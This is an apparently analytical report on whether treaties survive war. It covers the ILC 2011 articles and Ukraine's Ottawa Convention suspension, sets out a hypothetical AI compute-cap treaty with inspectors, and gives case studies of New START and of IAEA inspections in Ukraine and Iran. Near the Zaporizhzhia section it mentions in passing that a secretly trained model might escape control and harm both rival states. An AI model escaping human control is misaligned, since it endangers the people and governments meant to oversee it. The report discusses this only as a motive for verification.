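Judges once thought that war ended treaties. In 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" that did not outlast the first hostilities. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1823, holding that war at most suspends a treaty that creates permanent rights and is meant for war as well as peace. By 1929, in *Karnuth v. United States*, the court was sorting treaty provisions by type. Boundaries and land rights survived a war, but treaties of friendship and alliance did not, because their purpose was harmony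 between countries now at war. The court admitted that the law was "still in the making".

Many of the cases that followed concerned leases, inheritances and lawsuits, so judges had little reason to consider arms limits. Under the 1929 approach, an arms agreement between rivals would probably have resembled an alliance more than a boundary treaty.

The Institute of International Law, a private association of legal scholars, passed a resolution on the subject in 1912 and replaced its approach in *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985). Under the 1985 resolution, the outbreak of war does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the enemies. If only some members of a treaty go to war with each other, it also stays in force among the rest.

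Governments had avoided the question when they wrote the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties, in 1969. The Commission, which prepared the draft, had decided in 1963 to leave war out because covering it would have meant considering when the UN Charter allows the use of force. The negotiators then added Article 73, which leaves open any question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities. The Commission returned to the subject only in 2004.

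The 2011 articles are not binding. Caflisch, who steered them through their final drafting, recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the General Assembly took note of them in December 2011 but put off deciding what form they should take, and did so again in 2014. No convention has followed. A government can cite the articles and a court may find them persuasive, mainly where they restate rules that states already accept. The evidence of that acceptance is fairly strong for Article 3. It is thinner for the other articles, and the Commission conceded that it did not expect governments to supply much more information about their practice.

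### The rules in order of use

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) sets out a sequence of questions for a government that wants to know whether a treaty still binds it.

Article 3 provides that an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, either between the enemies or between one of them and a country outside the war. The Commission chose not to add a presumption that treaties survive, because it doubted that existing law went that far. Its definition of armed conflict is broad enough to include a blockade in which nobody fires a shot.

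If the treaty has a wartime clause, that clause decides the matter under Article 4. Britain's suspension of the 1936 naval treaty would have been an easy case under this rule. Most treaties have no such clause, and Article 5 then requires interpreting the treaty in the ordinary way, by its wording, context and purpose.

Where interpretation does not give an answer, Article 6 lists factors to weigh, including the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and the war's geographical extent, intensity and duration. The Commission wanted to limit the effect on treaties with many parties outside the war. On these factors, a three-day border clash would be a poor reason to suspend a treaty with forty parties.

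A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties under Article 9, and the notice takes effect when they receive it. They may object within a "reasonable time", which the Commission left vague because fixed deadlines seemed unrealistic in wartime. After an objection, the states must seek a settlement by negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means. Until they reach one, the legal question stays open and the state that sent the notice still controls access to its own sites.

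A state that delays can lose the right to suspend. Under Article 12, it loses that right if it knows how the war affects the treaty and behaves as though the treaty continues. The Commission meant this rule to preserve a minimum of good faith, but a cautious government lawyer might respond to it by advising the state to suspend early.

Suspension normally applies to the whole treaty. Article 11 lets a state suspend some clauses and keep the rest only if three conditions hold:

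- The clauses can operate separately from the rest of the treaty.
- The other parties did not regard them as an essential basis for joining.
- Continuing with the remainder would not be unjust.

The articles also allow enemies to make or amend treaties with each other during the war, if necessary through a neutral country (Article 8), so two belligerents could agree on a reduced form of inspection. After the war, reviving a treaty that has ended takes a new agreement under Article 13. If the treaty was only suspended, any party may call for it to resume, and whether it does depends on the Article 6 factors, most of which will have changed with the peace.

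Articles 14 and 15 treat the two sides of a war differently. A state acting in self-defence may suspend all or part of a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with defending itself. The state may not end the treaty on this ground, and it may not suspend rules designed for wartime, such as the Geneva Conventions. An aggressor may not suspend or leave a treaty because of the war it started if it would benefit from doing so.

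The difficulty is deciding who the aggressor is. The Commission left this mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. Until the Council decides, a state accused of aggression by its enemy can deny the charge and use the ordinary rules. The Commission acknowledged that the situation would "remain in limbo" until then.

### Arms control is not on the list

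An annex to the articles lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject suggests that they continue, at least in part, during a war. The list includes treaties on the law of war, boundaries, human rights, the environment, shared rivers and diplomatic relations, but not treaties on arms control.

Arms agreements do not lapse just because the Commission's list omits them, since the Commission offered the list only as a guide. But a party that wants inspections to continue has to argue for them from the Article 6 factors, without the support that the list's entry on shared rivers gives the Indus Waters Treaty.

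The annex also includes "multilateral law-making treaties". The definition that the Commission quotes covers treaties that create general rules without creating an international regime or system. An AI treaty with its own inspectors and declarations looks very much like a regime, so it might not qualify under this heading.

The list also includes the founding treaties of international organisations, so a treaty that set up an AI inspectorate would have a better claim to remain in force during a war. But the Commission accepted that the presumption may cover only some of a treaty's provisions. The inspectorate could keep its headquarters, staff and budget and still lose access to the data centres.

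### Breach, impossibility and changed circumstances

Article 18 of the 2011 articles lets states still use the peacetime grounds for suspending a treaty. The Vienna Convention sets out these grounds, three of which could matter in a war. The United States never ratified the Convention, so in a dispute with China it would rely on customary rules, which are broadly similar.

**Material breach** (Article 60) means rejecting a treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, a state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Under a second rule, which matters more for arms control, each member may suspend its own obligations towards everyone if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because a country that keeps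 to its limits while a rival ignores them is exposed to that rival whatever the other members do.

**Impossibility** (Article 61) requires the loss or destruction of something that the treaty cannot operate without. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. Neither inconvenience nor military disadvantage is enough.

**A fundamental change of circumstances** (Article 62) is the ground most obviously suited to a war, but also the hardest to establish. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform, and they must not have foreseen it. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the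 Vienna Convention came into force.

A state cannot invoke impossibility or changed circumstances if the problem results from its own breach of an obligation to another party, including the obligation not to attack.

Article 73 has led to a dispute over whether Article 62 covers war. The dispute took on practical importance in 2025, when Ukraine suspended the ban on landmines.

### Ukraine and the landmine ban

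The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer them, and they may not attach reservations. Article 20 allows withdrawal on six months' notice. But if the departing state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The convention does not mention suspension.

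Ukraine has been a member since 2006, and Russia never joined. On 29 June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal, but under Article 20 the withdrawal could not have taken effect before the end of the war. In July, 299 members of the Ukrainian parliament voted instead to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression stops completely, according to Babel. Ukraine's notice to the UN, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), gave 17 July as the date of the suspension and referred only to "the provisions of the Vienna Convention", without naming an article.

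The draft law gave fuller reasons. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, summarises them and argues against them. Ukraine relied on Article 62. It argued that it had joined the landmine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the Russian invasion had removed an essential basis of its consent. RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry also said the ban left the country in an unequal position and limited its right to self-defence under the UN Charter. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*, Zelensky's stated aim was "at least parity" with Russian forces.

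The case against Ukraine is based mainly on the convention itself. A promise that holds under any circumstances plainly covers war, and a rule that delays withdrawal until the end of a war would be pointless if a member could suspend the treaty immediately. Kolb accepts that a state entitled to leave a treaty must also be entitled to take the milder step of suspending it, but he points out that suspension would then be subject to the same delay.

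The argument from changed circumstances is harder to settle. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of war when it joined the treaty. Kolb answers that the test is what the parties actually foresaw, not what they could have foreseen. He thinks the war might count as a fundamental change, though perhaps not for the ban on using mines, because that rule was written for wartime. He concludes that Ukraine remains bound for now, with some doubt about Article 62, the rule on changed circumstances.

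Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also cite a leading commentary on the Vienna Convention, according to which Article 73 excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62 altogether. The International Law Commission seems to have disagreed, since Article 18 of its 2011 articles still lets states at war invoke changed circumstances. If the commentary is right, the argument would move from the Vienna Convention to the general law that the 2011 articles are meant to describe, and Ukraine could claim self-defence under Article 14. That claim probably fails too, because Article 14 does not override rules designed for wartime.

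Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected to the suspension between October and December 2025, and several other countries sent critical messages. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) gives the delayed-withdrawal rule as a reason. Members then met in Geneva and concluded, in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), that the convention does not allow suspension. They called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to stay engaged and proposed a continuing dialogue. Ukraine is not listed as a participant, but the meeting welcomed an updated mine-clearance plan Ukraine had submitted.

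A year later, on 3 December, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reported that Ukraine had not changed its position. The other members regard Ukraine as legally bound but have no way to make it comply. None of the objecting governments has treated the dispute as a reason to abandon its own obligations.

Five other members of the convention, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, avoided the problem. They gave notice in the summer of 2025 and were at peace when their six months ran out, so their withdrawals took effect, the last being Poland's in February 2026. The convention still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined despite a conflict on its own territory, as *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Matúšů, 2026) notes.

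The delayed-withdrawal rule was meant to hold members to the ban when they would most want to drop it, but it also gives a nervous member a reason to leave before a war starts. Kolb worries that such rules may discourage states from joining. In an AI agreement, the same clause could lead both rivals to give notice during a crisis, months before either had decided to fight.

### An AI treaty with no wartime clause

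Suppose two rival powers and thirty other countries have agreed by treaty to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, declare their large data centres and admit international inspectors. Members may withdraw on twelve months' notice. The treaty has no provision on war. One of the two powers then attacks the other, and within a week both have closed their data centres to inspectors.

Neither party can claim that the war itself ended the treaty. Each needs a ground for suspending it, and the table lists the arguments each could make under the 2011 articles and the Vienna Convention.

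| Ground | The attacked state | The attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Strong against enemy inspectors, weaker against neutral ones, weakest against the training cap | None in law, though it will probably claim to be the victim |
| Material breach | Only if the attacker also violates the AI treaty | Could cite the closed sites, but self-defence may justify closing them |
| Impossibility | Available for sites that are destroyed or too dangerous to reach | Not available for damage that results from its own unlawful attack |
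| Changed circumstances | Weak if the negotiators discussed the risk of war | Not available if its own unlawful attack caused the change |
| Ordinary withdrawal | After twelve months | After twelve months, unless Article 15 prevents it |

The attacked state has its best argument when the inspectors are citizens of the country bombing it. It can reasonably refuse them entry, particularly at data centres that help run its air defences. If the inspectorate offers a team from neutral countries instead, the state has to show that even their reports could help the attacker. Iraq's experience with UNSCOM would make that easier to argue.

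Exceeding the training cap is harder to justify as self-defence. The state would have to show that the cap is incompatible with its defence, and the Commission did not define "incompatible". A government that was losing a war and believed a larger model would help would say that the cap was incompatible. The other members could reply that the cap exists to prevent a danger to everyone, including the state that trains the model, and that such a rule must apply in war to be of any use. That reply would be much stronger if the treaty's preamble stated that purpose.

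The attacked state might prefer to suspend inspections and keep the cap, to reassure the neutral members. Article 14 appears to allow this, since it permits suspension "in whole or in part". But Article 11 does not allow clauses to be suspended separately if they were an essential basis of the other members' consent. The inspection clauses presumably were, because the other members accepted the cap expecting inspectors to check it. If so, a state that wanted only to keep inspectors out would have to suspend the whole treaty. Article 14 is more specific and probably prevails, but the articles do not state this.

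The attacker is in a much weaker legal position. Closing its data centres to inspectors would let it train models unobserved during the war, and Article 15 denies an aggressor that kind of benefit. But if the attacker is the United States or China, it can veto any Security Council finding of aggression. Both states will send notices claiming self-defence, and each will object to the other's. No one can impose an answer unless the treaty gives a court the power to decide. Even then, a state may reject the ruling, as India did when its suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty was ruled against.

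The thirty members outside the war have the clearest rights. The fighting does not suspend the treaty among them, or between them and either belligerent, so chips in neutral countries remain open to inspection. The attacker still owes these members access to its data centres, and it has no plausible claim of self-defence against them. If either power trains a model above the cap, the breach arguably changes the position of every member, and each could then suspend its own obligations. That would do more harm than the original suspension. It would free members from the treaty's limits, as the United States was freed from those of the 1936 naval treaty by a different legal route.

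If the treaty were suspended, few of its obligations would still bind the parties. Under Article 10, a state must still obey any rule that binds it independently of the treaty. The ban on using poison gas has become such a rule under customary international law, but no customary rule limits the size of a training run or requires a country to admit AI inspectors.

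## The war in Ukraine, 2022-2026: New START inspections end, nuclear inspectors stay

The United States has armed Ukraine and shared intelligence with it since Russia invaded in February 2022, but the United States and Russia have not been at war with each other. Even so, they never resumed inspecting each other's nuclear bases, and New START expired in February 2026. IAEA inspectors have worked in Ukraine for most of the war, and a few live at a nuclear power plant that Russian troops occupy.

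### What New START let each side check

New START took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, counting the warheads on missiles ready for use and one for each deployed bomber, however many the bomber could carry. It also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two governments exchanged detailed data on their forces every March and September. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and between these exchanges the governments notified each other when one moved or changed status. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to deal with complaints. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections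 and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

Inspectors checked warheads by visiting a missile or submarine base at short notice. The hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and confirmed its number by eye. They could do this up to ten times a year, and the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that the risk of exposure discouraged false declarations. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, the probability of finding at least one of those missiles in ten random picks would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two years of inspections would have raised that to 88%.

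### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

New START inspections had already stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and Russia had agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and had not restarted them.

Russia and the United States kept sharing information under New START for the first year of the war. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports that they exchanged data in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion, and that Russia gave notice in April before it tested its new Sarmat missile. Russia declared 1,549 warheads for September, one below the treaty's limit.

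In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Within a day Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States argued that the clause was for specific problems at specific sites and that Russia had named none. Russia also called off a commission meeting planned for that November and refused to set a new date. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both the inspections and the meeting. It was the first time the United States had accused Russia of breaking New START.

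President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty, and stressed that it was not withdrawing. Russia gave formal notice a week later and stopped sending treaty data and notifications the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia rejected.

The United States responded in stages, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It withheld its own data from 30 March, though it published its totals in May. From 1 June it also withheld treaty notifications and missile test data, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

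The American countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance with New START. Russia probably lost little from them, since the United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces in budgets and congressional testimony. From June 2023 neither country was willing to admit the other's inspectors, and the treaty ran for its last two and a half years without inspections.

### Russia's reasons and the American replies

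Russia's first complaint, made by its foreign ministry in August 2022, was that sanctions had ended normal flights between Russia and the United States and that American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors. It said American inspectors faced no such obstacles. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the American notice of an inspection "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*.

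Russia's complaint had some basis, because European countries and Canada had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. But the United States answered that it had been ready to host Russian inspectors since June 2022 and that Russia had not asked to send a team since February 2020. The United States must have issued at least some visas, since it later revoked them. Russia never announced an inspection to see whether its aircraft could get through.

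Russia's second complaint was about attacks on its bases. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a base for long-range bombers that New START covered. In his February speech Putin accused Western countries of helping with such attacks and called it theatre of the absurd for them to ask to inspect Russian nuclear sites at the same time. The United States had said after the first strikes that it neither encouraged nor enabled Ukraine to attack inside Russia.

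The strikes cannot explain the original refusal, because Russia had closed its sites four months earlier. An inspection would also have told Ukraine little about where the bombers were, since they stood in the open and commercial satellites photographed them regularly. An inspector might have learned more about guards, storage and air defences, so Russia had some reason to fear leaks, as MacDonald suspected in 2022, but the extra danger to the bomber bases looks modest. It is easier to see why a government would find it humiliating to show American inspectors a base that a country armed by the United States had just bombed.

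Finally, Russia objected to the American role in the war. It said the United States was seeking to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it, and that this amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the legal grounds for suspending a treaty. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's limits, based on an old dispute over how the United States had converted launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin set two conditions for resuming, that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks.

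The Biden administration replied that the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty and that the suspension would not deter support for Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss limits on long-range weapons whatever else was happening between the two countries.

Neither of Putin's conditions concerned flights, visas or leaks, which suggests that by February 2023 Russia was using the inspections mainly as leverage. Russia had also used suspension as leverage in 2007, when it stopped admitting inspectors under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe because NATO countries would not ratify a revised version, according to a 2023 essay for the Hoover Institution. India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty in 2025 was similar. In each case, a government gave up checks that it thought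 mattered more to the other side.

### What stopped and what continued

In February 2023, Russia promised to stay within New START's numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep announcing launches of long-range missiles. The United States made the same commitments.

| Element | After the suspension of February 2023 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | None | No right to inspect |
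| Data exchanges and treaty notifications | Russia stopped in February 2023; the United States stopped between March and June | None |
| Consultative commission | No meetings | Ended with the treaty |
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Both countries said they were observing them | None in law; Russia says it will observe them as long as the United States does |
| Notice of missile launches | Both countries said it would continue, under a separate agreement of 1988 | The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START |
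| Ban on interfering with satellites used for verification | In force, at least in the American view | Ended with the treaty |

The limits outlasted the inspections partly because a limit on American warheads was useful to Russia whether or not anybody inspected Russian bases. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits for a year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification.

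### What only inspectors could count

Satellites had always been the main American tool for watching Russian nuclear forces, and they remained available after 2023. According to the Hoover Institution essay, building many more launchers or bombers would be slow, expensive and hard to hide from satellites. However, only inspectors can reliably determine how many warheads a missile carries or how many missiles are inside a storage building.

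This mattered because adding warheads to existing missiles was the obvious way to exceed the limits quickly. Both countries had met the limits partly by loading missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, and both had spare warheads in storage.

American estimates became less precise as the time without inspections grew, but they were still useful. The State Department judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For 2024, it had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

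Russia could have gone slightly over the limit almost by accident. Warheads on a submarine's missiles stop counting when the crew unloads them for a long refit, and count again when the submarine returns to service. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each. Russia's total was only one warhead below the limit, so the return of a single submarine could have put it dozens over unless it removed others elsewhere. If the treaty had still been working, the United States would have learned of the change through notifications and the next data exchange.

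NTI's *The End of New START* notes that three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. The U.S. State Department conceded that even inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. It also concluded that the violations did not threaten American national security. The United States had well over a thousand deployed warheads of its own, so it could tolerate not knowing whether Russia had 1,550 or 1,600.

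### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. President Trump had called Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it. On the day the treaty expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal understanding to keep the limits for six months. Russia confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no such agreement (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026).

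Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Neither country can now check the other on the ground, so the arrangement depends on satellites, other intelligence and restraint. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the United States had not announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to load its reserve warheads quickly. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) reported his remarks for the Russian state broadcaster.

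Talks have hardly begun. In August, after six months without the treaty, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

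On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the result useful but badly insufficient and noted that there were still no negotiations on limits.

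The United States and China also broke off nuclear talks over a war or arms sales involving a third party. The United States ended its dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after the invasion. China held one round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China's refusal is the most worrying case for a US-China agreement on AI, because it took only arms sales to a third party, without any fighting.

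### Safeguards in a country at war

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and IAEA safeguards cover its civilian nuclear industry. The war disrupted these safeguards almost at once. Russian troops seized the closed Chornobyl plant on the first day of the invasion and the working Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March 2022.

On 8 March the IAEA announced that it had stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment at Chornobyl, where a large amount of used reactor fuel is stored. It lost the link to Zaporizhzhia the next day. A broken link does not necessarily break continuity of knowledge, because cameras can usually keep recording until inspectors collect the footage. Russian troops left Chornobyl at the end of March, and IAEA technicians travelled there and restored the link over the following months. The connection to Zaporizhzhia failed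 again several times that year.

Inspections continued in the parts of Ukraine that the government controlled, and Ukraine once asked for more. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect, and within days inspectors had visited the three sites Russia had mentioned. They found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Ukraine depended on foreign weapons and money, so disproving the accusation mattered more to it than whatever the inspectors might have learned. Since January 2023 the IAEA has also kept staff at Chornobyl and at the three working power plants under Ukrainian control.

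### The team at Zaporizhzhia

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, led a team across the front line to the Zaporizhzhia plant on 1 September 2022. Some of its members stayed, and the IAEA has kept people there ever since. The 37th team, of four specialists, took over in November 2026, according to *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (Karpenko, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster. On average, a new team has arrived about every six weeks.

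The team mainly monitors nuclear safety, unlike an arms inspectorate. The reactors stopped producing electricity in September 2022, but they and the used fuel still need cooling, and the cooling pumps need outside power. IAEA staff at the plant also carry out safeguards checks on the fuel.

For the first two and a half years, each new team travelled by road from Ukrainian-held territory. The IAEA had to agree the route and the hour with both armies, and both had to hold their fire while the old and new teams crossed. Fighting or a lack of security guarantees sometimes delayed the change by weeks. In December 2024 a drone hit an IAEA vehicle on its way to the plant, but nobody was hurt. After another crossing failed in February 2025, the IAEA changed the team through Russian-occupied territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty but did not ask the IAEA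 to leave the plant. Karpenko reported that Russian soldiers, national guardsmen and police guarded the November 2026 changeover.

The Russian operators have repeatedly kept the team out of parts of the turbine halls, where IAEA staff had earlier seen military vehicles. In July 2023, when Ukraine claimed that Russian troops had put explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings, the team had to wait about a month to see the first two roofs, and it found no explosives. At times the operators have also restricted whom the team could question. These restrictions fit the trade-off between transparency and security quite well, since they have often covered places where soldiers and equipment were likely to be, while the team could usually visit the reactors.

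### Why both sides put up with the IAEA

Russia and Ukraine would both suffer from a nuclear accident, because Russian troops and staff live beside the plant and Ukraine wants the territory back. The IAEA's presence also lets them make practical arrangements that they could hardly make directly. In June 2026 Grossi spent a weekend consulting both governments to keep a local ceasefire in place while crews cleared mines near a damaged power line (People's Daily's *IAEA oversees mine-clearing ahead of power line repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2026)). In September another ceasefire allowed crews to restore outside power (Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026)). Three weeks later Grossi still described the situation around the plant as extremely precarious (Sputnik's *Zaporozhye Nuclear Plant Teeters on Brink* (2026)).

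Each government probably also has its own reasons. Ukraine gets outside witnesses inside an occupied plant, from an organisation that still treats the plant as Ukrainian. Russia can present itself as a responsible operator and show the team damage from attacks that it blames on Ukraine. The IAEA makes this easier by refusing to say who is responsible for strikes on the plant. Karpenko reported Grossi's explanation that the agency's mandate is technical and does not allow it to do so. This frustrates both governments at times, but an inspectorate that named the attacker would probably soon lose the consent of at least one army.

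New START had none of these advantages. Its inspectors in Russia worked for the United States, which was arming Ukraine, and they counted the weapons Russia most relied on for its security. Stopping the inspections did not put both countries at risk of an accident. An AI inspectorate could fairly easily use neutral staff and avoid assigning blame, as the IAEA did. The shared fear of an accident would be harder to reproduce, though two warring governments might have a similar fear if each believed that a model the other trained in secret could escape control and harm them both.

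## Iran and the IAEA, 2025-2026: when the inspected sites are bombed

Both armies at Zaporizhzhia had reasons to keep IAEA staff at the nuclear plant. In Iran, the agency lost most of its access after Israel and the United States bombed sites it had been inspecting, in attacks that began on 13 June 2025. By early December 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, which had held enough highly enriched uranium for about ten nuclear weapons.

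### Who was bound by what

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Iran thereby promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The United States is also an NPT member, one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, but Israel never joined.

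The NPT does not forbid its members from attacking each other's nuclear sites. The IAEA's member states have passed resolutions declaring that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, but the IAEA cannot enforce them.

Iran is inspected under a separate agreement, in force since May 1974, whose only parties are Iran and the IAEA. The two were not at war, and the inspectors did not work for the countries bombing Iran. But one of those countries, the United States, sits on the IAEA's 35-nation board, which receives reports on what the inspectors find. The agreement has no wartime clause and lasts as long as Iran stays in the NPT. Iran could leave the NPT on three months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it has not done so.

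### From the board's finding to a second war

Iran had already cut back its cooperation in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It also closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA and stopped sending the agency early designs for new nuclear plants. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites and measure the uranium there.

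On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because since 2019 it had failed to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared locations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the inspection.

The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA halted inspections as soon as the Israeli attacks began and then withdrew its staff. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, and the president approved the decision a week later, according to UN News (2025).

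Inspectors regained some access in late August, when they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September the IAEA's Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work at every declared site, including the bombed ones. Two months later Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November, 19 of the IAEA board's 35 members voted for a resolution that pressed Iran for more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

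Inspectors still visited undamaged sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) records that they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the attacks. The exception, a power plant in the early stages of construction, held no nuclear material.

Diplomacy also seemed to be making progress. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due to begin in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time.

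### The June deal and the return to deadlock

Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1-3 June 2026. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi announced that inspections would take place. Iran answered that inspectors could visit the enrichment sites only after a final deal (News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)). Within days, the two sides disagreed about whether inspections were part of the interim deal or had to wait for the final one.

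No final deal followed. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks, and that it then reimposed a naval blockade (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). The IAEA could not carry out any inspections between the June and September board meetings, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026).

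The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board held off reporting Iran at five meetings to give it more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, reportedly by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). Three days later, Iran let inspectors back into Bushehr but no other site.

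The Associated Press reported in November that Bushehr was the only facility the IAEA had inspected "since last June" (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). This is consistent with the IAEA's own reports only if it means June 2026:

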